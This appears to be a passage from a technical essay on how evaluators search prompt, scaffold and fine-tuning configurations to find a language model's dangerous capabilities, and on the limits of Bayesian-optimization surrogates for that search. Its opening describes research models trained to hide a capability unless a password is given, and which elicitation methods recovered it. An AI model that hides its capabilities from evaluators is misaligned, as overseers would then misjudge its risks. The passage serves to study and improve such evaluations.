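*The Elicitation Game* provides evidence that isolated peaks can exist. The researchers trained language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. They trained some with standard password-locking and others with a new method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations on chosen inputs. The new method made the capability harder to recover without the password.

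On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the capability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it runs, did not. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's hidden capability. The results suggest that combining techniques helps, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

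The code result shows how a surrogate could go wrong. An evaluator who tested only the 132 configurations without fine-tuning would see only low scores. A surrogate whose kernel treated fine-tuning as a small change would then predict with high confidence that the other 2,376 would also score low.

Whether random trials would help depends on how many recipes work. If all 18 did, almost any random sample would reveal the capability. If only one recipe worked, but it worked with any prompt and scaffold, 60 random trials would miss the capability about 4% of the time. If that recipe also needed one particular prompt, they would miss it 45% of the time.

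But somebody built these models to have hidden peaks. The experiments show that a model can score low in most configurations and still have the capability. They don't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate how likely a hidden peak is.

### What a guarantee requires

To rule out a peak between tested points, the evaluator needs to know how much the score can change between neighboring configurations. Suppose no single change of setting can move the true score by more than 0.20. If a configuration has a true score of 0.10, the evaluator can rule out a true score above 0.80 within three changes of it, because 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 = 0.70. But Sclar and colleagues found a formatting edit that raised measured accuracy by 79 points. If the limit is 0.79, the evaluator can't rule out a true score above 0.80 even one change away, because 0.10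 + 0.79 = 0.89.

Bachoc and colleagues work out the cost for numerical settings and exact measurements. L is the known limit on the change in score per unit of distance, ε the accuracy required and d the number of settings. For a flat function, proving that the best score found is within ε of the true maximum takes about

(L/ε)ᵈ trials

With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 trials for two settings and 100,000 for five. Doubling L multiplies the number of trials for five settings by 32.

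The proof takes fewer trials where scores are low. Bachoc and colleagues show that, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of trials needed is proportional to the integral of 1/(f* − f(x) + ε)ᵈ over the space, where f* is the maximum. With two settings and ε = 0.1, a region where scores are 0.5 below the maximum needs about 36 times fewer trials than an equally large region at the maximum. They assume throughout that L is known, and say their results suggest that no method could certify its answer while adapting to an unknown L.

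Guarantees for Gaussian processes usually require a different constant, B, which limits the score function's complexity in the same way as the bound in ReElicit's theorem. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) say they know of no way to derive a numerical value for B from realistic knowledge of a practical problem.

They tested what happens when B is wrong, using a search that must never try an input whose value falls below a safety limit. The search uses the Gaussian process's intervals to decide which inputs are safe. They ran it 10,000 times on one artificial function:

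| How the researchers set the interval width | Runs that tried an unsafe input |
|---|---|
| True value of B (10) | 0 |
| B set too low (2.5) | 1,338 |
| Rule of thumb of two standard deviations | 2,862 |

The first two versions should have failed in at most 100 runs (1%). The failures in the second therefore came from a wrong assumption about smoothness. An evaluator who uses a surrogate to declare configurations harmless depends on the surrogate's intervals in the same way, but the dangerous error in that case is an upper limit that is too low.

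One possible remedy is to estimate B from the trials. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) does this with statistical guarantees and applies the method to physics simulators and a real inverted pendulum. Such guarantees still need assumptions about how the function behaves between the tested points.

### When the kernel is slightly wrong

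Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study a milder problem, in which some function allowed by the kernel is within ε of the true score everywhere. Even then, the standard intervals are no longer valid, and a search that uses them to discard options can discard the best one. It still keeps a near-optimal option, which may be good enough.

If the evaluator knows ε, the remedy is to widen the intervals. After t trials with noise variance v, the extra width on each side is

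(ε × √t / √v) standard deviations

With an error of 0.05, 60 trials and a noise variance of 0.01, that is 3.9 standard deviations. For a configuration with a predicted mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.148, the upper end of a two-standard-deviation interval would rise from 0.48 to 1.05, so the interval would rule out nothing. The formula covers the worst case, and the real error may be much smaller, but the evaluator doesn't know ε.

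Earlier results multiplied ε by a factor that could grow with the square root of the kernel's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent patterns it can fit. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that under extra assumptions about the kernel, the factor grows only logarithmically or slightly faster. Some multiple of ε still remains however many trials the evaluator runs. These results cover numerical inputs, so they don't directly apply to a list of scaffolds and recipes.

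A search method also cannot fully adapt to smoothness that is unknown in advance. Liu (2023) proves in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* that no method can achieve the best possible performance at two different levels of smoothness at once.

### Why searching makes a surrogate overconfident

A search concentrates its trials near the best configuration so far. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, explain that a misspecified surrogate, such as one with the wrong lengthscale or too low a noise variance, can become overconfident in that region. Their remedy gives each trial less weight. At half weight, the noise variance in the example doubles to 0.02, and the chance of exceeding 0.80 rises from 0.0015% to 0.007%. That is still far below the original 0.6%, so the remedy wouldn't correct a claim based on a badly wrong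 correlation.

Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, measured how searching affects calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. They fitted some surrogates to 100 random trials and others to 10 random trials plus 90 that the search chose, then tested both groups on 1,000 random points. For Gaussian processes, the mean squared calibration error rose from 0.003 with only random trials to 0.017 with mostly search-chosen ones, so the typical gap between predicted and actual rose from about 5 to 13 percentage points. For random forests, the error rose from 0.005 to 0.039, and the typical gap from about 7 to 20 points.

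Overconfidence did little harm to the search itself, and searches with overconfident surrogates generally found better points than those with underconfident ones. This is probably because underconfidence makes expected improvement behave more like random search. A surrogate that works well for finding a good configuration may therefore be poor evidence that no better one exists.

Researchers disagree on whether correcting the intervals during a search helps. Deshpande and Kuleshov (2021), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*, report that the correction helps a search reach the best point in fewer steps, while Foldager and colleagues found no general benefit. In one of their tests, tuning a neural network, the correction raised a Gaussian process's calibration error from 0.019 to 0.041. They suspect that searches provide too few trials to estimate the correction.

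### Checks an evaluator can run

The evaluator could reserve 20 of the 60 trials for randomly drawn configurations, leaving 40 for the search. The evaluator would record the surrogate's prediction for each random configuration before testing it. If all 20 score below the threshold, the results also limit the share of dangerous configurations to 14%, or 349 configurations, and this limit does not depend on assuming smoothness.

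The trials used to fit the surrogate can't replace new trials for checking its intervals. Pion and Vazquez (2025) point out in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* that a Gaussian process fitted to exact measurements passes through every score, so its intervals always contain those scores. Leaving out one trial at a time avoids this but introduces other biases. They also show that kernel settings chosen by maximum likelihood, the usual method, can give accurate predictions with badly calibrated intervals.

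For prediction, the surrogate should have a smaller error on the 20 trials than the mean score of the random first batch does. A search favours high scores, so the mean of all the fitted trials would probably be too high, and even a useless surrogate might beat it.

To check coverage, the evaluator counts how many of the 20 scores fall inside their 90% intervals. The intervals must include measurement noise, which raises a standard deviation of 0.148 to 0.179. If the intervals were correct, 15 or fewer scores would fall inside only about 4% of the time, so a count that low is a reason to distrust the surrogate. But if the true coverage were 80%, the count would be that low only 37% of the time, so 20 trials can detect badly wrong intervals but will often miss a moderate error.

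They can't confirm a probability of one in 69,000, since the whole list has only 2,508 configurations. Pion and Vazquez discuss conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals using observed errors and guarantees their average coverage without assuming that the surrogate is correct. Even with 95% coverage, about 122 of the 2,448 untested configurations could fall outside their intervals, by any amount.

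Coverage that is good on the evaluator's list may also be poor on new configurations. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) reports that when researchers chose kernels by their performance on the original data, coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.54 on one dataset whose conditions had changed and rose from 0.25 to 0.72 on another. *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes that a search causes a similar shift by choosing where to test, which is another reason to draw the reserved trials at random.

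The evaluator can also fit a second kind of surrogate, such as a random forest alongside a Gaussian process, and test the configurations where their predictions differ most. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because both are fitted to the same scores and a forest like SMAC's never predicts a score above the highest one it was fitted to.

*Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) takes a similar approach to designs with rare bad outcomes. Its method keeps several candidate models, drops those that the data contradict, and recommends a design that performs well under all the rest. An evaluator who can't tell whether the correlation between neighbours is 0.30 or 0.75 could likewise report the more cautious result, a 0.22% chance per configuration instead of 0.0015%. That result is cautious only relative to the models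 the evaluator considers, so they should include one in which neighbouring scores are unrelated.
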